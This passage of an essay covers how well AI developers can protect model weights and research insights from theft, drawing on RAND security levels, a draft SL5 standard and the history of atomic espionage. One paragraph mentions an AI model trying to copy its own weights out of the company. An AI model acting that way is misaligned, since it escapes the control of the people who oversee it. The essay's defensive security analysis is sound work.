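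The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The companies did not say that they had found the same weakness or used the same method. If OpenAI broke one algorithm and Anthropic another, each may still have a secret that the other lacks. They may also have worked "separately" and still had hints of what the other was doing, since their researchers read the same papers and many know one another. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described how a model helped to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, so it was reasonable to publish them, but every other laboratory could then see that AI could do this sort of work. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the December findings came before or after that publication.

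One pair of discoveries also cannot give a reliable rate. The public heard about these two because both companies reported them and the government issued a warning. A weakness that a company or an intelligence service found years ago and kept secret would not appear in any count. Some foreign service may already have found the same flaws, and it would have good reason to keep quiet.

The announcements have probably made the remaining secret harder to keep. Any researcher now knows that the weaknesses exist, that they are mathematical, and that AI models helped find them. The companies also said that the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards and are not connected to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of those standards. They left many other questions open, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their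 Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that they did not say whether the findings affect elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. Still, the government could hardly have persuaded organisations to replace their encryption without telling them that something was wrong with it.

The companies don't seem to be counting on a long monopoly. They noted that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies had planned to replace their own encryption several years from now, but they have moved the deadline up to the first half of 2027, and the most critical systems are due to be finished sooner.

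## How far today's defences can be expected to hold

Better security can make theft harder, but it can't stop a rival from learning from a product or working out a method independently. RAND's five security levels give a rough idea of how much harder theft could become and what that would require of a company. The first two levels require little, but at the fifth some researchers might have to live where they work.

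The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 4 also does everything in levels 1 to 3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list measures for protecting insights at each level, on top of those RAND had listed for weights. They present the lists as estimates of the minimum, not a complete standard.

### What each level adds

Level 1 is the security that any office should have, such as a second proof of identity at login, encrypted disks, sensible password rules and software that detects intruders. Level 2 extends these basics to the whole company, because an opportunist looks for any machine left unprotected. The company manages employees' phones, gives each job only the access it needs, destroys old drives and papers, and has a fixed procedure for people who leave. It also controls whether its secrets go into its models' training data, since a model might repeat them to a customer.

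These routine measures also matter against strong attackers. Russian intelligence broke into Microsoft's systems in 2023 through an account that didn't require a second proof of identity. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and at this level employees start to notice the security measures. The company labels documents by sensitivity, watermarks them, and uses software to restrict what anyone can do with a labelled file. It bans personal devices and USB drives from AI research. Monitoring software flags activity that is unusual for a given employee. Administrators get special access only while a task requires it, and the company divides its network so that an intruder on one machine can't easily reach the others.

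Linwei Ding pasted Google's documents into a notes program and uploaded them. Controls on the clipboard and on outgoing data would have made this much harder, but they would not have stopped him from photographing the screen with a phone. The ban on outside devices in research areas comes only at level 4.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company can probably reach level 3 and still look like an ordinary company. Level 4 is a bigger change because the company assumes that a capable state can defeat ordinary software. It runs its most sensitive work on isolated networks and requires two people for any access to the most valuable insights. It shields rooms against radio signals and adds noise to windows, since a spy can recover speech from the vibrations of the glass. Employees may work remotely only from approved places, and they must follow strict rules on foreign travel, report certain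 relationships and pass a check when leaving the building.

Some level 4 measures are meant to expose a spy who has already got in. Employees have to take holidays so that whoever covers for them can notice anything odd. The company can also put slightly different false details into different people's copies of a document, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. Because the network is isolated, engineers can't use AI coding assistants that run on another company's computers. This is a serious loss for most businesses, but less serious for an AI developer that can run its own model inside the network.

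At level 5, people who work on the most protected insights need a government security clearance or an equivalent check. They do all of that work at approved sites, where the company might provide housing, and they can't travel freely. The company buys equipment for different projects from separate suppliers, so a state that has compromised one supplier doesn't gain access to every project. The rules apply without exception, even when systems are down and the engineer who could fix them is off site.

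### How compartments limit a spy, and researchers

Many of these measures aim to keep outsiders out, while compartmentalisation limits the damage when somebody gets in anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting insights. At level 2 it is just a habit of sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. At level 3 the company gives each compartment a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement, and the login system enforces the list. At level 4 encryption separates the compartments, so even an administrator in one can't read files in another. At level 5 nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments.

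Suppose a company has twelve important insights and every researcher knows all of them. One spy can take all twelve. If the company divides them equally among four compartments, a spy in one compartment can take only three. A foreign service that wants all twelve has to recruit or plant a spy in each compartment without any of them being caught.

Compartments also hinder honest researchers. Someone who knows twelve insights can look for useful combinations among 66 pairs. Dividing the insights into four compartments of three cuts a spy's share of the secrets to a quarter, but each compartment then contains only three pairs, so the whole staff together can see just 12 of the 66, or about 18 per cent.

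These numbers are invented, and they make the loss look worse than it needs to be, because most pairs of insights are unrelated. A sensible company would draw the boundaries between compartments so that few useful combinations cross them, but it would sometimes guess wrong. For example, DeepSeek's engineers cut the cost of training V3 partly by designing the model together with the low-level code that ran it on their chips, and a security officer might well have put those two jobs in separate compartments.

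A company can recover some of the lost combinations by letting a few senior people see everything, but those people then become the best targets for a spy. Level 5 therefore rules out such access for the top compartments. That would be very awkward for a research organisation, where the most useful person is often someone who has worked on two projects.

Compartments also don't make a leak less likely. They may delay its discovery, since fewer colleagues understand the work well enough to notice that a rival has copied it.

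### Why companies can concentrate weights but not insights

Weights need much less compartmentalisation than code, because hardly anyone has to read them. RAND's level 2 therefore requires companies to keep weights only on servers, so a thief can't get a copy of the model by stealing a laptop, hacking an engineer's home network or searching a hotel room.

A company can't confine insights this way, because the people who apply them have to understand them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, six of which are new and specific to insights. These include reading over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside the building, drawing an employee out in conversation, and talking to former employees. Any of these could reveal a training method, though none would yield a weight file. The researchers encourage companies to centralise insights as far as possible, but doubt that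 anyone can isolate them completely.

Strong protection for insights is more disruptive than strong protection for weights. A company can protect weights by locking down a few rooms of servers, which leaves most of its staff unaffected, but to protect an insight from the same attacker it has to restrict the conversations, travel and everyday work of everyone who knows it.

### A first design for level 5

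The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has produced a first draft of what level 5 would involve, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft credits contributions from senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and from a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. The protected weights are kept only in sealed zones of this network, called "weight enclaves", each in a single building. The enclaves run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and programmers can't use them interactively. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that copying the weights would take impractically long even if nobody noticed. The company would have to set that limit low enough to allow for compression,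 since a thief could shrink the weights before sending them out.

The buildings follow the American government's rules for rooms where officials handle its most sensitive intelligence. They have double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, no wireless devices and, where fire regulations allow, no windows. The server racks weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, because a nearby spy can reconstruct information from the signals computers give off. Only people with the highest of five grades of vetting may be inside without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

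The design has a large commercial cost. The public can't reach anything on the protected network, so a company couldn't sell access to a protected model as it does now. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, and they argue that more and more of such a model's value would come from its use inside the company. They may be right, but a company that depends on sales would need a second, less protected model to sell.

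Enclaves would also make it harder to train one model across several sites. A company would have to carry any large amount of data between them on encrypted drives. The draft suggests that training might work with one such exchange a day, but it calls the idea speculative and says that training across sites may be impossible under the rule.

The enclaves protect weights far better than insights. Researchers work in the wider isolated network, where looser rules about what code may run let them try things quickly. The limit on outgoing data doesn't protect insights because they are small enough to fit within it, so their protection depends on the network's isolation, the building's security and the vetting of staff.

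#### How long it would take to build

The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. To meet the six-month target, a company must already have spent years finding and building suitable sites, setting up a vetting system and persuading chip makers to add security features before they finalise a design. The first draft covers only these slow steps and leaves many other necessary controls to later versions.

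Chips are probably the hardest part for an AI company to fix by itself. A model's weights have to be readable somewhere while the chip is using them, so the draft calls for AI chips that block the rest of the computer from accessing their memory and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial security guarantees excluded physical attacks. When the draft appeared, no company could have done everything it called for, however much it spent.

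Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough, since it can use only legally available records, while a government can also draw on intelligence. They aren't sure that anyone can reliably spot training data that an attacker has poisoned, or that encrypted links between distant sites would hold against a leading state. New evidence could settle the question about encrypted links fairly soon, but spotting poisoned data may need a research breakthrough.

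### What the companies say they can stop

The leading companies have promised much less than this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a security standard called ASL-3 for the first time. The standard was meant to protect weights from criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It did not cover state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic, such as those using newly invented attacks or a recruited employee. Shortly before applying the standard, Anthropic also excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process weights.

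Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on data leaving the servers and a requirement that two people approve access to weights. On paper, these controls are close to RAND's level 3, except for protection against the most dangerous insiders. This is consistent with the account of the two people who told the *Financial Times* that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level 3.

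Google DeepMind's safety framework, as it stood in 2025, used RAND's scale. It recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate that research. It didn't recommend level 5 for anything. OpenAI's framework, published in April 2025, required stronger security for models above a "High" threshold of danger and described suitable controls, but it didn't grade the attackers those controls should stop, which makes it harder for an outsider to tell what OpenAI was promising.

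A recommended level of security has not necessarily been tested. These documents set out what the companies intend, and outsiders can rarely check whether the controls work. Companies can also change these policies. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a voluntary framework, and new versions took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible in a fast-moving field, but outsiders cannot rely much on a promise that can change every few weeks.

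The companies now also have to consider that an AI model might try to steal its own weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes weight security among the barriers against a model that acts against the company's wishes. The draft standard treats an AI that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. Many of the controls against human insiders would also help against a model, but a model runs on the company's computers all day and can't be screened with a background check.

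### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced it had postponed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei said the company wanted time to "improve the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). More than 100 technical staff moved from work on more capable models to safety projects. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay could grow if the company isn't satisfied by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

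The delay is good evidence that Anthropic thought its security wasn't yet adequate for the next model, and that it was willing to lose some ground to rivals to improve it. The loss was not enormous. If AI methods keep improving at the average rate for 2012 to 2023, rivals gain about 13 per cent in computing efficiency in six weeks.

Six weeks is enough time to cut the number of people with access to the weights, tighten the limits on outgoing data and fix weaknesses that testers have found, but far too little to build a shielded site or change a chip. The delay protects only the new model, because it can't be stolen before it exists. Anthropic's existing weights and its staff's knowledge remain as exposed as they are under the current defences.

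Amodei would like governments to impose this kind of delay on everyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". These two aims conflict when one company delays alone, because the delay makes its next model harder to steal but gives foreign competitors time to catch up without stealing anything. A rule that applied only to American companies would have the same weakness.

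### Whether anyone can keep a leading state out

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to secure American AI systems at the highest level. Nevo helped write both RAND reports, and so does not underestimate the attackers. The case for trying is that weights are large, sit in a few known places and have to leave through an exit that the owner controls. A government can help by vetting staff, passing on warnings about foreign operations and supplying encryption equipment that private companies can't buy.

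The defence may not have to last long. A model that leads the field today will probably be well behind in a year or two, so a company that can defeat most state operations for that long will have protected most of what made the weights worth stealing. However, a model that can help someone build a weapon stays dangerous after better ones appear.

Some of the experts whom RAND interviewed in 2024 doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that makes its money from a model keeps the weights decrypted all day on thousands of chips, which technicians come in to repair. A state that can keep trying for years therefore has many places to attack. Even governments with security-cleared staff and isolated networks have lost secrets.

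The pessimists' argument is strong for models as companies run them now, but weaker for a sealed site with no customers. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, but it didn't have to bring terabytes back, and the draft standard never leaves anyone alone in the room, where they could take a drive. Nobody has built such a site for a leading AI model, so the optimists' claim is untested. The site may well protect weights against most attempts to steal them. There is much less reason to think it would protect insights, because researchers still know them when they leave.

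Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies could get better vetting through classified government contracts. But the Pentagon has blacklisted Anthropic, so one of the companies with the most to protect is currently poorly placed to get government help that way.

#### Whether the protection is worth the price

The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also disagreed about whether soundproofing and radio shielding were necessary or worth the money. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity had doubts, while most of those from the intelligence world thought these measures essential against states. The difference may reflect what each group has seen, since people who have spent their careers responding to criminal attacks have dealt with many stolen passwords but few hidden microphones.

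People also disagreed about whether the secrets were worth protecting with expensive measures that slow research. Those who wanted strong security mostly accepted that it would be very expensive, and those who stressed the expense mostly accepted that stopping a state would require it.

Reasonable people could disagree about whether strict security is worth the delay it causes, as a rough calculation shows. If it slows a company's research by a fifth, the company loses about 2.4 months of progress over a year. For a theft that would wipe out an eight-month lead, the measures are worthwhile only if they reduce the chance of that theft by at least 30 percentage points. A company that thinks a state is very likely to steal its methods would accept the delay, but one that expects rivals to work out the same methods soon anyway would not, because the lead it is protecting is shorter than eight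 months.

This counts only the company's own interest. If a stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the company's decision. A company deciding purely on commercial grounds would therefore buy too little protection for its most dangerous models, which is a good argument for outside rules on securing model weights. The argument is weaker for insights that only make training cheaper.

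### What to expect from each kind of attacker

The judgements below assume a leading company that protects its weights at about security level 3 and everything else somewhat less well. They concern theft, so they leave out distillation, independent discovery and orders from the company's own government.

| Attacker | Weights | Source code and insights |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | Very likely to hold | Likely to hold, with occasional losses |
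| Criminal group | Likely to hold | Roughly even chance against a determined group |
| Rival company | Likely to hold | Likely to leak within months or a few years |
| Ordinary state operation | May stop one attempt, unlikely to stop many | Unlikely to hold |
| Top-priority state operation | Unlikely to hold | Very unlikely to hold |

Opportunistic attackers usually move on when they find no easy way in. The occasional losses come from material nobody thought to guard, such as the OpenAI staff forum that a lone hacker read in 2023.

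Criminal groups have more patience, and Lapsus$ took source code from Microsoft and Nvidia. Model weights are harder to steal, and the absence of stolen models online suggests that these groups don't regularly get them.

A rival company would benefit most from the secrets, though it also risks the most if it is caught with them. It seldom needs to break in to learn about methods, because it can hire people who know them. Even level 4 security would do little to stop a researcher from resigning, waiting out any period of paid leave and then advising a new employer on those methods.

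Ordinary state operations are the hardest to judge. The controls that companies describe would make such an operation slow and risky, and a good security team might well catch one. But a leading state can learn from a failure and try again. Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks from ASL-3, which fairly reflects what a company at this level can promise. Insights are easier for a state to get, since one talkative or frightened employee is enough. A company should plan as if a foreign service that wants a particular method will get it.

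No AI company has defences designed to stop a state's top-priority operation, and the earliest date for any such defences is 2028. If a leading state has decided to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and several years on stealing one company's weights, it will probably get them. There is little public evidence on whether any state has made that decision. Until recently, a software company would have been a surprising top priority for a state, but a model that can do AI research by itself or break widely used encryption would be a strong candidate.

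## What happened to the secrets of nuclear weapons

Nobody has publicly described a leading state's full-effort attack on an AI company, so how a company would fare against one is largely guesswork. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, gives firmer evidence. The US government guarded the project about as closely as it knew how, and the Soviet Union made it a leading target for its spies. Both countries have since opened many of their files, so historians can compare what the spies took with what Soviet scientists did with it.

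### How the project guarded itself

General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran the project. Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that Groves put the laboratory that designed the bombs at Los Alamos, on a remote plateau in New Mexico, because universities seemed too likely to leak secrets. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a floodlit fence nine and a half feet high around the technical area, with a second fence around the whole community. Everyone needed a security clearance and a badge. From December 1943 censors read personal mail, and until autumn 1944 residents could leave the area only in an emergency.

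Groves wanted strict compartments inside the laboratory as well. Robert Oppenheimer, its director, thought scientists who couldn't talk to each other wouldn't solve the problem. They compromised by letting members of the scientific staff attend a weekly meeting on the laboratory's work and read any document that would help them, while technicians learned only what their own tasks required. Even so, patrols picked up about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock away.

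These measures worked against the enemies they were mainly designed to stop. According to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, no German or Japanese spy got into the project, and physicists in both countries heard only rumours. Security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks, most of them careless talk, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*.

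The Manhattan Project's security staff thought they had kept its secrets from the Soviet Union. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes an internal history from 1944, which concluded that prompt action had stopped "any substantial amount of Project information" from getting out. By then, a physicist on the project had been working for Soviet intelligence for more than two years.

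Secrecy itself also revealed information. In April 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, wrote to Stalin that British and American scientists had almost stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned that they were probably working on an atomic bomb.

### Four spies at Los Alamos

Historians have identified four Soviet spies who worked at the laboratory.

| Spy | Job at Los Alamos | What he knew about | Authorities identified him | Public learned of him |
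|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior theoretical physicist | The whole bomb design, and some of the methods for making its fuel | 1949 | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist, aged 19 | Experiments on the plutonium bomb | 1950 | 1995 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | The shapes of some explosive parts | 1950 | 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army electrical technician | Firing circuits and test measurements | 1955 | 2019 |

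Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, offered to spy for the Soviet Union in late 1941. He moved to Los Alamos with a group of British scientists in 1944 and passed on detailed information about the bomb, including sketches and dimensions. Hall volunteered to spy in autumn 1944. Greenglass sent drawings and notes to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who ran a spy ring in New York. None of the three knew about the others.

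What Seborer handed over is still unclear. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, traced him through the files of an FBI informant. A friend of the Seborer family had written to the informant that Oscar "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb". The *New York Times* later suggested that Seborer had probably known more than the other three spies. Carr (2020), a historian at Los Alamos, rejects this in *Oscar Seborer*, noting that Seborer was a technician who knew about a few electronic components and that no record shows what he stole. Carr's account is more convincing, because the friend's remark was second-hand and the friend was not a physicist.

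Dividing the work into compartments probably limited Greenglass and Seborer to a small part of the design. It did little to limit Fuchs, because he belonged to the scientific staff, and Oppenheimer had insisted on letting the scientists talk freely. Stricter rules might have reduced what Fuchs learned, but they might also have delayed the bomb past the end of the war.

The authorities identified all four only after the first Soviet test, in August 1949. American codebreakers had been working for years on old Soviet telegrams, in an operation later called Venona, and a few weeks after the test they deciphered one that pointed to Fuchs. His confession in January 1950 led the FBI to his courier, and the courier led it to Greenglass. Hall's name also appeared in a telegram, but he went free because he admitted nothing and the government didn't want to reveal in court that it had broken the code.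 Seborer had left for the Soviet bloc by the time the FBI learned of him.

The laboratory's security caught none of them, much as Google's monitoring missed Linwei Ding's first uploads. There were probably others. In summer 1944 a stranger left a package of secret papers at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never found out who it was.

Most of the spies acted from conviction, not for money. Hall explained decades later, in a statement quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, that "an American monopoly was dangerous and should be prevented". An AI researcher could come to believe the same about a company's or country's monopoly on AI, and a check for debts and foreign bank accounts wouldn't reveal that belief.

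### From the American test to the Soviet one

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of virtually identical design on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later.

Soviet leaders had been slow to use what their spies sent. In October 1941 Moscow received a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, but nothing happened, according to the historian David Holloway in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the secret police, suspected the information was too good to be true. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942. As late as May 1945, Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

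Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin turned the Soviet bomb project into a crash programme and told Kurchatov to spare no expense. The Soviet government had known a good deal about the bomb for nearly four years, but made building one a national priority only after the Americans had used theirs publicly. An AI company that releases an impressive product may likewise spur its rivals more than a spy could.

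Kurchatov also had to hide where his ideas came from. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he presented stolen information to his colleagues as suggestions in meetings and seminars, and they then did the research themselves. This took more time, but it also meant they understood the results.

#### What the CIA expected

American forecasters expected the secret of the atomic bomb to last longer than it did. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, reports that in October 1946 the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest. It repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

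It did so again on 20 September, three weeks after the test (Burr 2009). An American aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska had picked up radioactive debris on 3 September, and other officials were already working out where it had come from. President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

The CIA's main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet Union's uranium supply. Groves had secretly bought up what he took to be nearly all the world's uranium, and geological surveys from before the war suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. The CIA's analysts trusted the surveys over better evidence. An informant reported that a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany was making 30 tons a month of a very pure metal used in refining uranium, and wartime aerial photographs supported the report. The whole United States made between three and five tons of the metal a year. The analysts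 concluded that the Soviet Union couldn't have enough ore to need that much of it.

People who knew more secrets often made worse forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, notes that Groves, who knew more about the project than anyone, gave estimates of up to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take about five. Groves knew how hard the industrial work had been and didn't believe that a ruined country could repeat it. He was right about the difficulty but didn't account for what Stalin could force people to do. He also seems to have left espionage out of his estimates, although he knew more about it than the other forecasters did.

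### How much time the spies saved

Most estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet bomb program fall between six months and two years. The Department of Energy puts it at 12 to 18 months or more, and Burr at a year or two. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites six months to two years for Fuchs alone. The Department of Energy and Burr both rely on the same passage in Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, so their estimates are not independent.

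If spying saved the Soviets one to two years, perfect secrecy would have delayed their bomb to between August 1950 and August 1951, giving America a lead of five to six years instead of four. The date the CIA thought most likely, mid-1953, would still have been about two to three years too late, so spying explains only part of its error.

The time that spying saves is hard to estimate because a bomb needs both a design and nuclear material, which are developed in parallel, and it is ready only when the slower work finishes. If the material takes 48 months and spies cut the design work from 54 months to 40, the bomb is ready only six months sooner, because the scientists have to wait for the material. If the design would have taken 45 months without spies, stealing it saves no time. These numbers are invented, but something similar happened in the Soviet Union, where factories produced enough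 plutonium for a bomb only in mid-1949 and the test followed within about three months.

In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get its uranium. A search party had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov thought saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Many historians think the spies saved about as much time, though a year saved on one reactor need not mean a year saved on the bomb. By 1951 the programme involved over 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

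The espionage still had value despite the uranium shortage, because the spies also sent information on how to produce the material. Fuchs had helped to design an American enrichment plant before he went to Los Alamos. Kurchatov also learned from stolen reports which approaches to fund and which to drop, and such guidance helps with every part of a programme.

#### The quarrel over credit

After the Soviet Union collapsed, some of its former intelligence officers said that their information had been the foundation of the Soviet bomb. Soviet nuclear scientists were furious and published secret records to show how much they had done themselves. They admitted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing approaches that wouldn't work, but pointed out that it left many questions for them to answer.

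Both groups had reputations to protect. Mark Kramer, a Harvard historian, thinks espionage helped the scientists "a lot more than they were willing to acknowledge", according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*. But Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior of those scientists, wrote that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union already had a strong community of physicists, who could have built a bomb without the spies but would have taken longer.

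The second Soviet test gives Holloway some support. In September 1951 the Soviet Union exploded an improved bomb of its own design. If its scientists had refused to copy the American bomb, they might not have had a working one until about then, so the stolen design may have saved them roughly two years. The saving could have been larger, because they learned from making the copy, or smaller, because making it took time they could have spent on their own design.

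For AI, the closest parallel to the Soviet Union of 1945 is a rival with good researchers and too few chips. It could learn from stolen methods what to try and what to avoid, but it would still have to find the hardware. Stealing the weights of a finished model would be more like stealing a bomb than stealing its blueprint.

### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb, is a harder case because the most important idea came after Fuchs, the best-placed spy, had left. He attended a secret conference on the weapon in April 1946 and went back to Britain that June. American calculations in 1950 showed that the design he knew about wouldn't work, and in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a very different approach that did.

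Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, drew on a declassified 1952 memorandum by Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe wrote that if Soviet scientists had followed the information Fuchs gave them, "it must have led to the same failure". On this view, the theft may have hurt the Soviet Union more than it helped.

Wellerstein (2013), in *The Spy, the Human Computer, and the H-bomb*, partly disagrees that Fuchs's information was worthless. The design Fuchs supplied was wrong, but published Soviet documents show that his 1948 material persuaded officials that the Americans were serious about the hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists used it to argue for a full programme of their own before the country had tested an atomic bomb. Wellerstein's view fits the documents better, though Soviet leaders might well have started a programme anyway once they had the atomic bomb.

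Hirsch and Mathews suspect that the real leak was the first American hydrogen bomb test, in November 1952. A skilled laboratory could work out how the bomb had functioned from traces in the fallout. Bethe thought this had probably helped the Soviet Union, but said he couldn't prove it. There is a good reason to doubt it. Andrei Sakharov, who led much of the Soviet design work, wrote in his memoirs that he and a colleague had collected fresh snow after the test to look for debris, but that a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain.

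Soviet scientists may therefore have found the idea by themselves. Bethe had called the American discovery the result of "a series of accidents" and wrote that it would be a most remarkable coincidence if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. The Soviet project did so within about three years. Inventors may misjudge how unusual their ideas are, and AI companies should bear this in mind when they estimate how long they alone will have a method.

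| Country | First atomic test | First test of a true hydrogen bomb | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

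American scientists who studied the debris from the Soviet test of August 1953 concluded that the device wasn't a true hydrogen bomb, though some accounts date the Soviet hydrogen bomb to that test.

Bethe said British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from samples of fallout from the 1955 Soviet test, which the United States had given them. China's speed puzzled him. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62*, an American intelligence assessment from 1962, judged that the Chinese nuclear programme had depended heavily on Soviet help from the start. But the Soviet Union had sharply cut that help by about 1960, seven years before China's hydrogen bomb, and Chinese accounts credit the country's own physicists. France took more than three times as long as China, although it had started earlier and was richer. All the later countries knew a hydrogen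 bomb was possible, but that evidently wasn't enough to make them equally fast.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuges

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in Amsterdam with FDO, an engineering firm. FDO worked for the Dutch partner in URENCO, a British, Dutch and German company. URENCO enriches uranium for power stations using centrifuges, which can also enrich uranium for bombs.

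In autumn 1974, Khan spent 16 days at the enrichment plant in Almelo translating documents about the newest German centrifuge into Dutch, although he wasn't supposed to see the most sensitive designs. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and reported him. The firm moved Khan to other work in October 1975, and in December he went to Pakistan and didn't come back. He had taken centrifuge designs and, perhaps just as useful, a list of the companies that supplied the parts.

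The Dutch authorities had been watching Khan. Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that they had let him go because the CIA wanted to follow him and learn more. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because prosecutors hadn't properly served him with the summons.

Pakistan was enriching uranium by the end of the 1970s and could probably have built a bomb by the mid-1980s. It held its first nuclear tests in May 1998. Khan's network sold centrifuge drawings and parts to Iran from 1987, and later provided centrifuges to North Korea and Libya. Libya also received plans for a bomb. In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next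 day.

One well-placed insider therefore contributed to the nuclear programmes of four countries. Iran's basic centrifuge was derived from the designs Khan took in the 1970s. Half a century later, Israel and the United States were still trying to undo some of the damage when they bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025.

The same centrifuge drawings produced different results in different countries. Pakistan committed a great deal of money and many engineers to using them. Iran needed almost twenty years to begin enriching uranium on any scale. Libya never got a useful plant running, partly because it lacked the tacit knowledge needed for such machines.

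Khan reached URENCO's secrets through a subcontractor and a translation job, which shows how suppliers can expose protected technology. His case is a weaker guide to how long stolen AI would stay useful. An old centrifuge is still useful because a bomb needs the same kind of uranium as it did in 1975, whereas an AI method from a few years ago is usually of little help to a company trying to lead the field. An old stolen model could still help someone who only wants to do a particular kind of harm.

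### Why so few countries have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than eighty years after the first test, nine have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. If secrecy is the main reason so few countries have them, AI companies have some reason to hope it can protect their code.

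In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began an experiment to see whether outsiders could design a nuclear bomb from published information. It gave the job to a few young physicists with new doctorates and no experience of weapons. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work. Within about twenty years of the first bomb, secrecy about design had evidently stopped being much of a barrier, at least for trained physicists.

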